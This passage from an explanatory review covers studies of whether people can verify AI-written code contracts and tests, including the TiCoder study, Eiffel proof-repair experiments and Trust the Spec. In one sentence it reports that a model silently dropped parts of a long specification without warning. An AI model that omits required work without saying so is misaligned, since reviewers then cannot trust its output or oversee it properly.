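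A model can also do the comparison. The tool in *claimcheck* (2026) uses one model to translate a formal contract back into plain language and a second to compare the translation with the original requirement. For Dafny, the second model also reports which clause differs and in which direction. If the translation omits a clause, the comparison may go wrong in the same way as a human reader's. One variant reduces this risk by also showing the second model the contract.

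### Judging examples instead of formulas

People who can't judge a formula may still know what a function should return for a given input. TiCoder, which Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe, relies on this. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests from the same request. TiCoder runs each test on each candidate, and some candidates pass while others fail. It then scores the test:

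score = size of the smaller group / size of the larger group

TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score, which is the one that splits the candidates most evenly, so either answer will eliminate about half of them. If the user approves the test, TiCoder discards the candidates that fail it, and otherwise it discards those that pass.

In the user study, 15 people each did three tasks. For each task, GPT-3.5 had written four faulty programs, and the researchers added a correct one. Participants had to find the correct program, if there was one on their list. They did one task by examining the programs with no help, one after approving or rejecting two tests, and one after filling in the expected output of two tests. They could also run the programs.

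| | No tests supplied | Approve or reject two tests | Fill in two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. Part of the improvement may come from having fewer programs to examine, since correct answers about the tests cut the list from five programs to three or four. Lahiri calls the participants professional developers, but only six of the 15 worked in industry.

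One of the tasks was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw a test giving 0 as the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] approved it, but half of those who had to fill in the answer themselves wrote 3. Recognising the right answer was apparently easier than producing it, though Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a test that gave 3. In another task both tests had wrong outputs, and everyone who was asked to approve or reject them rejected both, so participants weren't simply agreeing with whatever they saw.

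If the user makes a mistake at this stage, TiCoder discards every correct program. Even if the user makes no mistakes, two approved tests specify the correct output for only two inputs.

### Help from a static checker

People also had trouble judging contracts before language models wrote them. In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues gave 30 students JML contracts that Daikon had inferred from test runs of three Java classes. Depending on the class and the university, the students misjudged an average of 9.1% to 31.7% of the valid clauses and 26.1% to 58.6% of the invalid ones. They worked on paper and had only about 25 to 40 seconds per clause, so haste may explain some of the errors. But the Python programmers spent much longer on each postcondition and still missed half of the invalid ones.

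An earlier study, *Invariant Inference for Static Checking* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2002), had more encouraging results. It examined how such automatically inferred contracts help people who use ESC/Java. According to Staats and colleagues, the 33 participants usually found it easy to remove the invalid clauses, except where ESC/Java handled a clause badly. The checker probably explains the better results, since the students in the later study didn't have one. However, a checker gives no warning if the contract and the code contain the same mistake.

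*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* tested how people cope when a proof fails. Volunteers had two hours to repair nine faulty Eiffel programs whose contracts were already written, using the prover AutoProof to check each repair. Ten of them could consult GPT-4o mini, and 15 worked without a model. The group without the model solved more tasks, and nobody with the model solved the hardest one, but novice programmers did better with the model.

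Some participants got stuck in what the researchers call a "hallucination loop", in which the model suggested a plausible repair, the proof failed, and the participant kept trying variations without understanding why. The most successful participants gave the model both the code and the prover's output and then adapted its suggestions. This worked especially well when the output included a counterexample. The study had only 25 participants and used a small model from 2024, so its comparison between the groups is weak evidence about current models. The difficulty of working out why a proof failed is more likely to have persisted.

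In one of the nine tasks, the mistake was in a contract. The precondition of a clock's `set_hour` routine allowed 24, but the class invariant required hours to be below 24. A failed proof can show that the two conflict, but the programmer has to know how a 24-hour clock works to decide which one to change. Some participants told the model at the outset that the contract was wrong when the fault was elsewhere.

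No experiment has measured whether people do better with a concrete failing input than with a failed proof. There is good reason to expect that they do, because people rarely look for a counterexample to a contract that seems right, and a tool like Proof2Test can supply one. A reader who sees that the invalid postcondition for `common` requires [1, 1] can tell that something is wrong. For a weak contract, though, the reader needs to see a wrong output that satisfies the contract, such as the empty list.

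### Whether contracts are easier to review than code

The best argument for reviewing contracts is that they can stay the same while the code changes. A contract for sorting requires the result to be in order and to contain the same elements as the input, whether the code is a ten-line bubble sort or a full implementation of TimSort. Lahiri adds that one well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of contracts on individual functions.

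*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes a simulated online banking system that a model wrote and whose code nobody read line by line. When the system grew from one-time to scheduled operations, the code became much longer, but its main invariant, a conservation rule, and the proof of that invariant stayed the same. The evidence that the system worked came from inspecting its simulation output, which is weaker evidence than an independent test. Once the specification grew beyond a few pages, the model sometimes dropped parts of it without warning, so a reviewer would also have had to check for missing sections.

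For short functions, it is doubtful that contracts are easier to judge than code. The code of `common` is about six lines of plain loops, while one line of its contract misled nine readers in ten. No study has asked people to judge both the code and the contract of the same function. TiCoder's 40% for people without tests can't be compared with Kaufman and Murali's 49% and 74%, because choosing one program from five is harder than answering yes or no.

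The form of the contract probably matters as well. Kaufman and Murali's participants had about twice the odds of judging an assertion correctly if it contained a type check or an arithmetic equation. If it contained an "if... then" condition or a property of individual elements, the odds were about a third lower. The researchers compared many features without correcting for chance, so these differences are only suggestive. But quantified contracts in languages like Dafny consist largely of the two harder forms, and the error in the mislabelled Dafny contract was at an "implies". A reader who doubts a short executable assertion can also run it on an empty list, which isn't possible with a contract that quantifies over an infinite set. Nobody has tested whether people judge contracts that can't be run less accurately.

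The participants in these experiments also had an advantage over users who don't read the code. Kaufman and Murali's programmers could compare each postcondition with code they knew to be correct, whereas a user who hasn't read the code can only compare the contract with their own idea of what they want. They may know what they want better than any participant knew the researchers' functions, or they may not have considered a case such as the empty list.
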